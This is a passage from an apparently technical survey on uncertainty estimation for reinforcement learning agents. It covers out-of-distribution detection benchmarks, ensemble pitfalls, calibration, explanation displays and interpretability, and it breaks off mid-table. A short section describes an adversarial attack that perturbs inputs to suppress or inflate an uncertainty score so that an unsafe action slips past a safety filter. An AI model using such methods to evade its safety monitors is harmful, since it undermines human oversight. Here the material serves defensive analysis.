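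Later tests are less favourable to ensembles. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained PPO agents on four simulated walking and swimming robots and four Atari games. They created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or the size of the robots' body parts, and by using later game levels that the agents had never reached. They reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar state has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

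Disagreement between four value networks scored 0.93 on the swimming robot but 0.17 on the four-legged Ant, where the signal was higher in the familiar state about five times out of six. One possible reason is that value uncertainty on Ant also rose whenever the robot's body left the ground, as it does at the start of every episode. The ensembles had also learned their tasks badly, earning 989 points on Ant against 5,190 for an ordinary agent, so this is weak evidence against ensembles in general. Masksembles, a design with partly overlapping networks, scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on seven of the eight tasks. No method scored above 0.60 on *Space Invaders*, probably because its later levels look much like the earlier ones.

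*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in the lunar landing game. The ensemble, which predicted the next state instead of the return, had an average AUROC of 0.720. A limit low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps would also have flagged 64% of normal ones.

How hard a fault was to detect depended on where the abnormality was. Random sensor noise produced states that looked wrong, and the best detector scored 0.999. Delayed sensor readings were much harder to detect, with a best score of 0.697, because each reading was an ordinary state that arrived too late. The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's movement only when the main engine fired, with a best score of 0.636.

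Detectors that look at sequences of observations instead of single ones have had mixed results. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one such detector, DEXTER, reliably found anomalies that persist over time. In the lunar landing test, however, a similar detector scored only 0.533 on delayed readings. The best detector for delays compared the observed next state with predictions based on the current state and action, much like the remedy for the slippery floor. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also relies on a learned model of how states follow one another.

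No uncertainty estimate works best in every setting. Dropout did badly in the grid but beat an ensemble in Flögel and colleagues' navigation tests, and *SEVI*'s evidential critic missed more unsafe runs once the scene changed. A good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a filter will detect a different fault, so designers need to test it on the faults they expect.

### Deliberately altered observations

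Someone might also tamper with what the agent observes. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Li and Gal in which images altered to fool a classifier raised its epistemic uncertainty. False sensor readings raised the uncertainty of Zhang's power grid agent too.

An attacker can target the uncertainty estimate itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes a search for a small change δ, within a preset limit, that minimizes the uncertainty U(x + δ). Such a change could get an uncertain action past a filter. Maximizing U instead would trigger the fallback repeatedly, which could stop a vehicle in traffic. The paper implements the attack for image recognition, not for agents that choose actions, but the same search is possible whenever an attacker can calculate or estimate how U changes with the input.

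Defences against attacks on the uncertainty signal are at an early stage. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identifies only one earlier work that proposed any, and its proposals included adding attacked examples to the training data. Tampering may raise the signal if the attacker ignores the filter, but designers shouldn't rely on this.

### Equally good actions

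A filter that measures how the networks vote can raise false alarms even in completely familiar situations. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, trained an ensemble to reach a goal in a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles. The agent could move up, down, left or right. If the goal is above and to the right, moving up can be exactly as good as moving right. Half of the networks may then vote for each move, which looks the same as a split vote caused by a lack of training.

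To correct for this, the researchers measured how evenly the votes split in the scene with an unknown obstacle. They then replaced that obstacle with a familiar one, measured the split again and subtracted the second result from the first. What remained should come from the unknown obstacle and not from the equally good routes around it. They set the limits so that both versions of the filter gave about the same number of false alarms:

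| Filter | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 0% |
| Split vote | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Split vote minus familiar scene | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The subtraction prevented about a third of the remaining missed dangers. But replacing the unfamiliar obstacle requires knowing which one it is, and a system that knows this could warn of the danger without using the ensemble. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable familiar scene to future work.

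The networks' vote can split even when they nearly agree on the value of each move. For example, one network may assign two moves Q-values of 8.0 and 8.1 while another assigns them 8.1 and 8.0. Comparing the Q-values avoids this problem where they are available, but Eilers and colleagues designed their method partly for agents whose Q-values are hidden.

A policy's action probabilities have the same weakness as votes. Bykovets and colleagues point out that a low probability for the chosen action may only mean that another action is just as good. In their Atari tests, measures based on these probabilities scored between 0.45 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

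### Errors that actions share

Q-values cause false alarms of their own when a filter looks at each action separately. Suppose three networks value two actions as follows:

| Network | First action | Second action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Mean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

The standard deviation is about a third of the mean for both actions. A per-action filter that limits this ratio to 0.2 would reject both and use the fallback, even though every network gives the first action a higher value than the second, by the same amount.

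This can happen because much of an action's return depends on events that follow either action. The networks might disagree about how long a traffic jam further ahead will last, for example, and the jam would delay the truck equally in both lanes. That uncertainty disappears when the agent compares the lanes:

Var(Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) + Var(Q₂) − 2 Cov(Q₁, Q₂)

Both variances are 10.7, and so is the covariance, so the variance of the difference is 10.7 + 10.7 − 21.3 = 0.

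Now suppose the same numbers are paired differently, as (10, 5), (6, 13) and (14, 9). Each action has the same mean and standard deviation as before, but the differences are 5, −7 and 5, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Network B now gives the second action a much higher value than the first. A filter that tests each action separately can't distinguish this ensemble from the unanimous one, although the choice between the two actions is in doubt only in this one.

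Chenreddy and Delage preserve the pairing in their offline method by treating each network's Q-values as a single vector. A related problem affects reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Adding 5 to all of a network's scores doesn't change which answers it prefers, so training doesn't prevent the networks' scores from drifting apart by a constant. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that this can inflate the standard deviation across networks, and adds a training penalty to prevent it. In Q-learning, the rewards fix the scale, so a constant difference between networks is more likely to reflect real uncertainty about the future.

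Shared uncertainty still matters if the agent has an alternative that avoids it. Suppose all three networks value stopping at 8. The first action then beats stopping by 2, −2 and 6, so network B would rather stop. If the traffic jam also affects the stopped truck, the networks might value stopping at 7, 3 and 11, and the first action would be better by 3 in every case. A filter could therefore test the difference between the proposed action and the fallback:

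allow action a if mean(D) > k × standard deviation(D), where D = Q(a) − Q(fallback)

With k = 1, this rule stops the truck in the first case (2 is less than 3.3) and lets it drive on in the second. The rule works only if the networks can estimate the fallback's value reasonably well. It could also fail in a completely unfamiliar situation, where the networks may agree on the difference by chance, so a separate limit on the overall spread would still be useful.

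An ensemble of PPO critics cannot provide the difference between actions, because each critic rates only the state. Disagreement among the critics can be a warning about the state, but not about the choice of action.

### Separating the two kinds in practice

Some filters use separate limits for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which helps only if the two estimates measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found that for many methods the two estimates rose and fell almost together. Some overlap is unavoidable, because even the true aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation as high as 0.45 with the epistemic estimates. This may be because ambiguous pictures are also hard to learn from.

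The researchers suspect that the excess correlation arises mainly because both estimates come from the same network outputs. They got less correlated, reasonably accurate estimates by measuring epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the network's internal features for a picture and those for the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities. A driving agent could similarly use a feature distance for epistemic uncertainty and a return distribution for aleatoric uncertainty. But in Zhang's power grid, novelty detectors based on input features did not predict where the agent lost reward, so a cleaner separation can make the epistemic signal less useful.

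Other agents make it harder to separate randomness from lack of knowledge. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) trains several agents together and notes that disagreement within its ensemble reflects both the randomness of the other agents' actions and a lack of knowledge about how they behave. Traffic mixes the two in the same way. The simulated towns would produce the opposite error. A return distribution would contain both 10 and −10, and the agent would treat its ignorance of local driving habits as chance.

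The true amounts of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are rarely known in reinforcement learning, so Charpentier and colleagues tested whether the estimates at least behave as they should. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with training and be higher in environments very different from the training one. An agent that uses it to vary its actions should also learn faster and cope better with change than one that uses aleatoric uncertainty. Of the four kinds of estimate they added to a DQN, only evidential networks had all these properties. With ensembles and dropout, epistemic uncertainty neither fell with training nor rose in unfamiliar environments, the two properties that matter most for a filter. With deep kernel learning, which compares a state's internal features with those of known states, it rose in unfamiliar environments but didn't fall with training.

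These tests check the direction of change but not the amount. Meinert and colleagues showed that the data cannot determine how an evidential network divides its uncertainty, so a network that passes the tests may still divide it wrongly. An imperfect division can still help, as it did in Seo and colleagues' block-plucking test. Before setting two limits, designers can check how strongly the two estimates correlate on recorded episodes. If they nearly always rise together, a second limit will add little protection.

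### How the filter changes its own data

Mittag and colleagues emphasise that an agent's actions affect its next state, whereas an image classifier's answers have no effect on the next picture it receives. A filter that replaces the agent's actions therefore changes the inputs to its own uncertainty estimate.

This matters most for agents such as PPO, which learn only from the experience of their latest policy. Bykovets and colleagues argue that such an agent is familiar only with a narrow band of states along that policy's usual routes. It may even have forgotten states it met early in training. Suppose a truck has always driven at highway speed, and a false alarm makes it brake to 5 metres per second. Driving that slowly is unfamiliar, so the uncertainty stays high and the filter keeps braking, which turns one false alarm into a long stop. The EQN truck that waited until it timed out was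 stuck for a similar reason.

Designers can reduce this risk by training the agent with the filter on, or by starting some training episodes in the states where the fallback leaves the agent. They also need to recheck the limit. If the limit is set to the highest uncertainty in past familiar episodes, a first false alarm is rare, because a filtered agent behaves exactly like an unfiltered one until the first alarm. After the fallback has acted, the agent may be in states those episodes never included, so further alarms may be much more common.

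The filter also prevents anyone from observing what a blocked action would have done. If it replaces 1,000 lane changes with braking, the records contain only the outcomes of braking. Nobody can tell from those records how many alarms were false, and retraining on them won't teach the agent about the blocked lane changes.

Adding more familiar data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's mathematical examples, it rises from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the number of familiar observations grows from 2 to 32. By contrast, in the example with the 10% and 90% outcomes, just ten observations from the unfamiliar place reduce epistemic uncertainty from 0.368 to at most 0.006.

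The practical remedy is to try some of the blocked actions where mistakes do little harm, in a simulator or under supervision. A simulator helps only if it includes whatever made the situation unfamiliar.

### Calibration and changing conditions

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its size matches the errors that occur. If a critic predicts a 10% risk for many actions, for example, about one in ten should end in a violation. The AUROC doesn't test this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a filter has a limit of 1, and a change in conditions multiplies every score by the same factor:

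| Conditions | Scores of harmless actions | Scores of dangerous actions | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | Blocks only the dangerous actions |
| All scores tripled | 0.6 to 1.8 | 3.6 to 5.4 | Also blocks many harmless actions |
| All scores halved | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Misses every dangerous action |

The ranking is perfect in all three rows, with an AUROC of 1, but the limit works only in the first.

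In the lunar landing tests, one detector separated abnormal from normal scores well but had a poor alarm limit. It had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after a fault began (a run without an alarm counted as 334). Its limit was the highest score on separate normal data, and abnormal scores often stayed below that limit even when they were higher than normal scores from the same moment of the flight. When the fault exaggerated all of the lander's movements, this detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps. For the same fault, a detector based on recent sequences had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but took only 27 steps.

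The size of an ensemble's disagreement can change for reasons unrelated to danger. Young proved that in a linear model with more weights than data points, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance for an unfamiliar input, even with the same data. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of disagreement also depends on the task. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trained an ensemble on expert demonstrations and set the limit at a high quantile of the ensemble's variance on that data. When the agent drew its actions from a differently shaped probability distribution, the variance often stayed below the limit, so the penalty for uncertain actions almost disappeared.

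*UNIQ* uses conformal calibration to correct the scale. In a common form, designers take separate cases with known outcomes and divide each actual error by the estimated uncertainty. If 95% of these ratios are below 3, they multiply future estimates by 3 to get a margin that should cover about 95% of errors. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but the coverage is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. For example, the factor of 3 may be far too small if the road turns icy.

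Calibration checks can also miss a lack of knowledge. In the simulated towns, a network that predicts a 50% chance of a safe crossing is perfectly calibrated, because half of all crossings are safe. But in any particular town, the crossing is either always safe or never safe. Young shows that such a predictor passes every calibration test and that recalibrating it changes nothing.

After deployment, designers can compare how often the filter raises an alarm with the rate they expected when they set the limit. A higher rate suggests new conditions or a change in scale, but a lower rate can also be a warning. On the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the alarm rate fell from 5% to 2% while the predictions got much worse.

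## Explaining a single choice with uncertainty

When a filter stops a truck at a junction, an engineer can use the numbers that triggered the stop to explain it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) divides explanations of single actions into two families. Feature importance (54 works) identifies the parts of the agent's input that led to the choice, while expected outcomes (31 works) describe what the agent predicts will follow. Uncertainty estimates belong with expected outcomes because they describe the predicted return and its reliability.

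### A car that may turn or go straight

Hoel and colleagues give an example from their junction with dense traffic. The truck is creeping forward at 1 metre per second. A car from the left has just turned off, and the car behind it had to slow down. If this second car also turns, the truck can cross safely. If it goes straight on, it will cross the truck's path. Because the car is moving slowly, the agent predicts it will probably turn, and "go" has the highest average return.

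The agent here is an IQN, so it also provides a quantile curve, which plots the predicted return against the quantile level. For "go", the curve is positive at most levels but falls below zero at the lowest ones. The variance is 12.0, a standard deviation of about 3.5. With any variance limit below 12.0, the fallback stops the truck and prevents a collision.

These numbers support an explanation such as "The truck stopped because driving on, though it would probably have worked, had a small chance of ending in a collision, and the spread of possible returns was above the limit."

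A quantile curve contains only returns, so the explanation doesn't include the other car. Hoel and colleagues identified the cause by looking at the scene. A hidden side road could produce a similar curve. To check the cause, an engineer could replay the scene in the simulator with the car already turning and see whether the low end of the curve rises.

The variance is also a poor guide to how likely a collision is. Suppose "go" can lead only to a crossing worth 10 or a collision worth −10. If p is the chance of a collision, the variance is 400p(1 − p), so a variance of 12.0 implies that p is about 3%. But the smoothed training loss narrows the learned distribution, and correcting for that gives about 5%. Discounting and the penalty for near misses change the figure again. A passenger would find "about a one in twenty chance of a collision" more useful than "a variance of 12.0", but the designers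 would first have to check that estimate against real outcomes.

The stop also depended on the limit. Hoel and colleagues tested this kind of agent with several limits on the standard deviation, including 4.0 and 3.0. The truck would have driven on with a limit of 4.0 but stopped with a limit of 3.0. A complete explanation therefore includes the limit and, ideally, the reason for choosing it.

Another pair of quantile curves shows that agents can predict similar risks and still act differently, so explaining a choice also requires knowing the rule that turns the curve into an action. When buildings hid a crossing car at the junction with sparse traffic, the agent trained to maximize average return and the cautious agent trained with CVaR both predicted a negative return with a probability below 10%, but only the cautious agent avoided the collision.

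The curve also can't show how much experience supports it, because an IQN has no ensemble.

### Why not that action?

People often ask why an agent did not do something else. A log of rejected actions can answer this if it records, for every decision, the preferred action, its uncertainties, the limits, the result of each test and the action the agent finally took. The following entries are invented, but use the EQN gate's rules with an aleatoric limit of 1.5 and an epistemic limit of 1.0, both on standard deviations:

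| Situation | Preferred action | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Action taken | Why not simply "go"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car that may turn | Go | 3.5 | 0.4 | Stop | The outcome varies too much |
| Very fast crossing car | Go | 0.9 | 2.6 | Stop | The networks disagree too much |
| Slow car, truck too close to stop | Go | 3.5 | 0.4 | Go | "Go" failed, but the fallback repeated it |
| Steady stream of cars | Stop | 1.2 | 0.3 | Stop | Stopping has a higher average return |

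The answer for the slow car is about risk: "Driving on usually works here, but sometimes it ends in a collision." Waiting a few seconds may resolve the uncertainty, because the car will either turn or go straight.

With the fast car, the explanation is that the agent stopped because its estimates were unreliable in that situation, not because it predicted a crash. In Hoel and colleagues' test with such a car, the ensemble still gave crossing the highest average value.

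In the third entry, the truck can no longer stop before the junction, so the fallback returns the agent's own choice, "go", even though it failed the test. If the log contained only the final action, "go" would appear to have passed, so the log needs separate fields for whether an action failed and whether the agent carried it out anyway. The truck drives on because of how the fallback is designed, not because of the agent's estimates.

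In the last entry, the filter had no effect. The agent did not choose "go" because it gave "go" a lower value than the action it preferred. The gate tests only the preferred action, so the log contains no test result for "go". The log of a per-action filter would include that result.

A penalty rule doesn't reject any actions, but an engineer can still log how many points each action lost. In the earlier overtaking example with k = 1, overtaking lost 5.5 of its 10 points and scored below keeping the lane. The engineer can then correctly say that the agent didn't overtake because overtaking lost too many points for uncertainty, although this doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty.

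### Advice for a person who makes the decision

In medicine, the agent may only recommend an action, and a clinician decides how much weight to give it. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) applies the method of Clements and colleagues to treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agent learned from hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, for four hours at a time. It chooses from 25 actions in each of 752 patient states.

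If aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low, the agent has had enough data to learn that the conditions of patients in this state progress in very different ways. Festor and colleagues conclude that the clinician should watch the patient especially closely. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the agent has had too little data or has not learned well enough, and the clinician should give its recommendation little weight.

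The researchers first checked the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates in small grids. In a grid without randomness, they removed nearly all the training data about leaving the central square, and the epistemic estimate rose at that square. In another grid, wind pushed the agent off a cliff edge 20% of the time, and aleatoric uncertainty was higher where the agent had farther to walk along the edge. In the sepsis model, states that occurred more often mostly had lower epistemic uncertainty.

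Their sketch of a display therefore includes a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty and a separate estimate of how much the patient's outcome may vary. Separating them seems sensible because a clinician could not tell from a single "uncertainty" score whether to distrust the advice or prepare for several outcomes.

Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the most uncertainty and leave those with high confidence to the AI. This is much riskier than using the score as a warning, because the networks can agree on a wrong action, and nobody would be checking the patients for whom that happened.

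### Forecasts for each future step

A return combines everything that may happen later into one number, so even a full return distribution doesn't show when an event is likely to occur. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly along two paths. Flying down brings four coins worth 1 point each, one after another. Flying up brings a treasure worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which reveals little about how different the two plans are. The discounted rewards at each step make the difference clear:

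- **Down:** 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- **Up:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Temporal Reward Decomposition trains a network to output, for every action, a list of the discounted rewards expected at each of the next several steps. The final entry is the sum of all expected discounted rewards after those steps, so the whole list adds up to the Q-value. The training target is the reward just received, followed by the list for the best action in the next state, discounted and shifted by one place.

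The researchers retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games. Training ran about 10% slower, and the new agents scored about as well as the originals. In one *Space Invaders* scene, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two predictions were sharp peaks, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while later ones were spread over several steps. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent predicted an earlier reward from firing at once than from waiting, but after that the two forecasts were the same. The reason to fire at once is therefore to get the same reward slightly sooner.

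If each reward can only be 0 or 1, the expected reward at a step is the predicted probability of receiving a reward of 1 at that step. Towers and colleagues call this the agent's confidence. But values of 0.5 at steps 23 and 24 could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or two possible rewards with a 50% chance each. The predictions also come from a single network, so this confidence does not include epistemic uncertainty.

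Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast events as well as rewards. For a collision, the method can learn the probability h steps ahead from the forecast for h − 1 steps:

Pₕ(s, a) = expected Pₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The expectation is over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy takes there. The method also learns forecasts for actions the agent would not choose, so the actions can be compared. For the slow car, the forecasts might show a 4% chance of a collision three seconds from now for "go" and none for "stop". This explains more than the quantile curve because it includes the event and its timing. Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method in Taxi, a grid game in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger.

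They left full outcome distributions to future work, and a thesis by Salomonsson takes this up. For a yes-or-no event such as a collision, the probability at a given step already describes the whole distribution, so the extension matters most for quantities. Suppose the average predicted gap between two vehicles is 10 metres. The gap could be 10 metres every time, or 1 metre half the time and 19 metres otherwise, and only the full distribution distinguishes these cases.

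Salomonsson tested the method on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, and on a simulated mobile network, where an agent adjusts the tilt of antennas. The forecasts can be used to explain a finished policy or to choose actions. When they were used to choose actions, the agent performed comparably to standard methods. Using the same forecasts for both purposes has the advantage that the explanation describes numbers that determined the choice. A separate forecaster could predict an action's consequences correctly even if the agent chose it for another reason.

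### Visual indicators and competence scores

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Approach for Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Peixoto and Azim, 2024) proposes an interface for a DQN with Bayesian uncertainty estimates. One screen shows the environment, the agent's view of it, the value of the current state, a heatmap over the agent's input, and the Q-value of each action with a visual indicator of its uncertainty. A viewer could see, for instance, that the action with the highest Q-value is also the most uncertain.

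Peixoto and Azim compared their agent with an ordinary DQN and three improved versions, and found that estimating uncertainty can make decisions more efficient and stable. They also expect the interface to help people understand the agent and have more confidence in it. The comparison between algorithms supports only the claim about decisions.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, built a toolkit that helps designers find the moments worth explaining. It runs a trained agent many times and scores every step from −1 to 1 on up to seven measures. Three of them describe the value of the situation, how fast that value is changing and how far it differs from what the agent expected. The other four are closer to the signals that filters use:

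- **Confidence:** how strongly the policy favours some actions over others.
- **Riskiness:** ideally, the gap in value between the best and worst actions.
- **Stochasticity:** how much predicted returns or next states vary because of chance.
- **Familiarity:** how closely an ensemble agrees about the next state.

Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its largest possible value. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a Confidence of about 0.76, and four equal probabilities give −1. Confidence has the same weakness as split votes, since it is only 0 when two of the four actions are equally good and each has a probability of 0.5.

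The researchers recorded 1,000 runs for each of three agents, and the results show that the scores are easy to misread. A one-legged robot called Hopper performed very well but had an average Confidence of −0.8. Its Confidence in controlling the foot rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. In the Atari game *Breakout*, Stochasticity was highest in a group of runs where the agent had sent the ball above the wall of bricks. The ball then destroyed bricks without the agent's control, and these runs had the highest average score. High aleatoric uncertainty can therefore accompany a good outcome, and a person would miss this if the display only turned red.

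The third agent commanded an army in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its aircraft normally attacked the enemy's command centre, which had no defence against them. In one run, Confidence in commanding the aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning back just as the ground troops began to attack enemy soldiers, and feature attribution also identified this change. The researchers suggest training the agent to keep its ground troops out of such fights when it has aircraft.

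Only Hopper had an ensemble for measuring Familiarity. Its average Familiarity was close to the maximum because the test used the robot's normal environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether Familiarity would fall in an unfamiliar one. For Riskiness, the researchers replaced the gap in value with the gap between the two highest action probabilities, so it is similar to Confidence and doesn't measure possible harm.

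### Do these displays help people?

There is little evidence that showing people a reinforcement learning agent's uncertainty helps them predict its failures or rely on it appropriately. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, only 55 included a user study. Festor et al. did not test their display with clinicians. Towers et al. and Ruggeri et al. illustrated their forecasts with examples but did not test them with users.

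The closest evidence is a 2020 study by Sequeira and Gervasio, which used an earlier version of their measures. Participants watched short video clips of agents with different abilities and limitations, showing moments selected using the measures. Some measures conveyed an agent's abilities better than others, and a variety of them helped viewers understand what the agent could and could not do. This supports using such measures to decide what people should look at. It is weaker evidence for showing people the uncertainty itself, because they still have to interpret the number.

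People could easily mistake a high score for a prediction of failure, even though most of the highest-scoring cars in Marvi and colleagues' simulations did not fail.

Asking people whether they trust the agent more also doesn't show whether displaying its uncertainty helps them judge its decisions. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right. Without the display, users accept 70 of the right decisions and 10 of the wrong ones. With it, they accept all 100. They trust the agent more, but they now accept 20 wrong decisions instead of 10. Researchers would need to count accepted mistakes and rejected good decisions separately, and compare users who see the uncertainty with users who see only the agent's action. They should also include cases in which the uncertainty signal is wrong, such as the slippery floor where the networks' disagreement fell, because a display that helps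 people in ordinary cases might make them less careful in those.

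## What uncertainty signals reveal about internal reasoning

A quantile plot or a log of rejected actions explains a choice with numbers that the agent's networks produced. It is tempting to go further and treat those numbers as a record of how the agent reasoned. Doing so mixes up three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The signal predicts error | Higher values where the agent goes on to do badly, on new data | On the slippery floor, disagreement fell as errors grew |
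| The signal depends on certain observations | A change in the signal when someone hides or alters those observations | The explanation describes a second network trained to imitate the agent |
| The agent uses the signal to choose | A change in the choice when someone alters only the signal | The signal comes from an output the policy never reads |

Most of the evidence from driving and robotics supports only the claim that uncertainty predicts error. Even a signal that predicts failure may not show when to intervene. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that uncertainty identified failing runs of language-model agents, but no single estimate reliably located the step where intervening would help.

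Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they claim that brain activity represents uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) list four tests in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*: the activity should change with uncertainty, still do so when related features stay fixed, not change with unrelated features, and affect behaviour. Holding related features fixed matters for driving agents too. A signal that rises before a collision, as in the intersection tests, may partly track falling expected return, so researchers would need to compare states with the same expected return.

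### Signals the policy never used

Ensemble variance is a property of the set of networks, and no single network computes it. In the earlier overtaking example, the five networks' Q-values for overtaking had a standard deviation of 5.48, but each network receives the state and outputs its own Q-values without access to the other four.

A filter added after training doesn't change the Q-values, so the variance can't explain why the networks gave overtaking the highest average value. The variance explains even less in an actor-critic agent, because the actor normally picks actions without using the critic once training is over. Disagreement among critics then affects the agent's action only if a filter uses it.

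One can reply that the agent is the whole system, including its rule for choosing actions. The filter on Hoel and colleagues' highway truck helps select the truck's action, so lowering a rejected action's variance without changing its mean could lead the truck to take that action. An agent defined this way uses the uncertainty signal by design.

This reply seems right, but it covers only the last step of the decision. It explains why the truck stayed in its lane when a lane change had the higher mean Q-value, but not how each network arrived at its Q-values or why the networks disagreed.

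Other designs bring uncertainty closer to the learned part of the agent. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave one network two outputs, for Q-values and for uncertainty, and used the uncertainty to guide exploration. But during training they stopped the uncertainty output from changing the layers the two shared, to avoid disturbing the Q-values. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also recommends learning the two separately. This separation is sensible engineering, but it means uncertainty affects what the agent does without being part of how it estimates value.

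Uncertainty can also shape a policy during training and then play no part in the trained policy's decisions. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) trains both the actor and the critic to be pessimistic about uncertain returns. In its demonstration, an agent has to reach a target near a circular danger zone. The best route on average is a straight line, but a cautious agent should go around the circle. Pessimism during training explains why an agent learned the detour, but the trained policy may take it without estimating any uncertainty.

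In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the policy receives two sets of numbers from the network's memory, one for what the agent believes and one for how certain it is. The learned policy can respond to uncertainty directly, though it might learn to ignore it. Researchers could test this by changing the certainty numbers while holding the belief numbers fixed and seeing whether the action changes.

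Anyone using an uncertainty signal to explain an agent's reasoning would need to check that it measures uncertainty. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) describes an agent with a module whose outputs include "confidence" and "uncertainty". The module's own training loss measures only how well it predicts the network's next internal state, so that loss doesn't require the "uncertainty" output to be high when the agent is likely to be wrong.

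### Attributing uncertainty to observations

Researchers often use Shapley values to find out which features of an observation, such as the cells of a game board, an uncertainty signal depends on. They hide all the features and reveal them one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the signal when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features.

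Suppose an agent's uncertainty is 8 when cells A and B are both hidden, 2 when only A is visible, 4 when only B is visible, and 0 when both are visible. Revealing A first reduces uncertainty by 6, and then revealing B reduces it by 2. If B is revealed first, each cell reduces it by 4. A cell's Shapley value is its average reduction over the two orders, which is 5 for A and 3 for B. Together they account for all 8.

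The calculation needs a prediction for every combination of visible cells, but an ordinary agent has never trained on a partly hidden board. The usual solution is to train a second network to imitate the agent's predictions on such boards, which means that the explanation describes the imitation. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, published in November, instead built one network that both acts and explains. It has three parts:

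1. An encoder turns the board, with any cells hidden, into a belief. This is a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that summarises the board.
2. A Q-head uses the belief to predict the mean and the variance of the return for each action.
3. A decoder fills in the hidden cells with contents that are plausible given the visible ones.

During training, the algorithm hides random cells and moves the belief from the partial board closer to the belief from the full board. When the agent plays, it receives the full observation and takes the action with the highest mean return.

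If C is the set of visible cells, G the return and O the full observation, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(G | C) = Var(Q(O) | C) + average of Var(G | O)

The first part is observational uncertainty, which comes from the hidden cells. The second is inherent uncertainty, which remains when the agent receives the full observation, for example because its opponent plays at random.

Suppose one cell is hidden, with two equally likely contents. With the first, the agent is certain to win and earn 1, and with the second, it earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. The Q-value is then either 1 or 0, so the observational part of the variance is 0.25. The variance given the full board is either 0 or 1, so the inherent part is 0.5, and the total is 0.75.

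In Minesweeper, the player never sees the mines, but their positions count towards inherent uncertainty. "Hidden" refers only to cells that the researchers cover up to explain the agent, so observational uncertainty is zero by definition when they cover nothing.

The researchers calculated Shapley values for both parts, for the expected return, and for the entropy of the agent's belief about the hidden cells. Entropy counts every difference between possible boards, including those that don't affect the return. Revealing a cell can therefore make the agent more certain about the board without making it more certain about the value of its move.

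### Results in tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper

Farhadyar and colleagues used tic-tac-toe and a four-by-four Minesweeper board with three mines. These boards are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values for comparison by going through every combination of visible cells, 512 in tic-tac-toe and 65,536 in Minesweeper. One tic-tac-toe opponent played at random, and the other played perfectly except for some random moves, which became rarer during training.

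The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's Shapley values and the exact ones. The mask-aware DQN also trained on partly hidden boards, but had no belief. The last column gives the results for a standard DQN explained by a second network.

| Game | Quantity explained | EXPOSURE | Mask-aware DQN | DQN and second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
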